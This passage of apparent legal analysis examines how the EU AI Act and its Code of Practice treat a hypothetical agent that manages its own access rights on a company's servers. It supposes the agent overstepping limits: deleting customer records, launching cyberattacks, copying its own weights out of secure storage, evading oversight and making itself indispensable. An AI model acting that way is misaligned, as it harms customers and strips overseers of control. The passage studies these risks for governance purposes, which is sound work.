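In case B, the developer of the model behind the agent has duties under the Act if the model carries systemic risk. A developer that follows the Code should consider, when assessing loss of control, what software customers may build the model into, what tools it can use and how independently it acts. An agent that manages its own access rights is an obvious scenario to test. If the developer also sells the agent, it must monitor the model as part of that product.

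The company that uses the agent has none of these duties. The Code applies only to model providers, and the oversight duties in Article 14 probably do not apply to an agent that runs a shopping site. The developer should make it easier for users to report serious incidents, such as by telling them about any direct reporting channel, but the Code cannot oblige the company to use such a channel.

What the developer must report depends on the damage and on whether it learns that its model was involved:

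| What happens in case B | What the Code requires of the developer |
|---|---|
| The agent causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An initial report within two days |
| The agent carries out a serious cyberattack, or the model copies its own weights out of secure storage | An initial report within five days |
| The agent deletes the customer records | An initial report within 15 days, if this counts as serious harm to property or infringes EU law that protects fundamental rights |
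| The staff can no longer run the servers without the agent | No report |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company uses the model through the developer's servers, the agent cannot reach the weights. If the company downloaded a freely available model, another copy would hardly count as an escape from secure storage, though the agent could be just as hard to stop. The developer also could not effectively recall the downloaded model, because the company would still have its copy.

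Passive loss of control, described in the last row of the table, can happen without an incident or a fault in the model, so neither the developer nor the AI Office would have any reason to hear about it.

Under Principle 16, people would choose whether to delegate at all. The closest EU equivalent is the Code's fifth step, which bars a developer from proceeding while the risk is unacceptable. It covers development as well as sale, so a developer that follows it might have to stop training a model. But the developer makes that decision, using criteria it wrote. It must describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision, and it may answer that they do not. No public body has to approve a model before a developer builds it, although the Commission can order a recall later. The democratic approval Green proposed for public agencies has no counterpart here.

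The fifth step also covers a developer's use of its own model. Suppose the company in case B is a leading AI developer and gives the agent authority over the servers where the company trains new models. Under the Code, the company would have to consider whether the agent could evade oversight or automate AI research, and could continue only if it judged the risk acceptable. It would then have to make the choice that principle 16 describes, though it is less clear how the Act applies to a model kept entirely for internal use. The company with the shopping site can give its agent the same authority over its own servers without having to assess loss of control.
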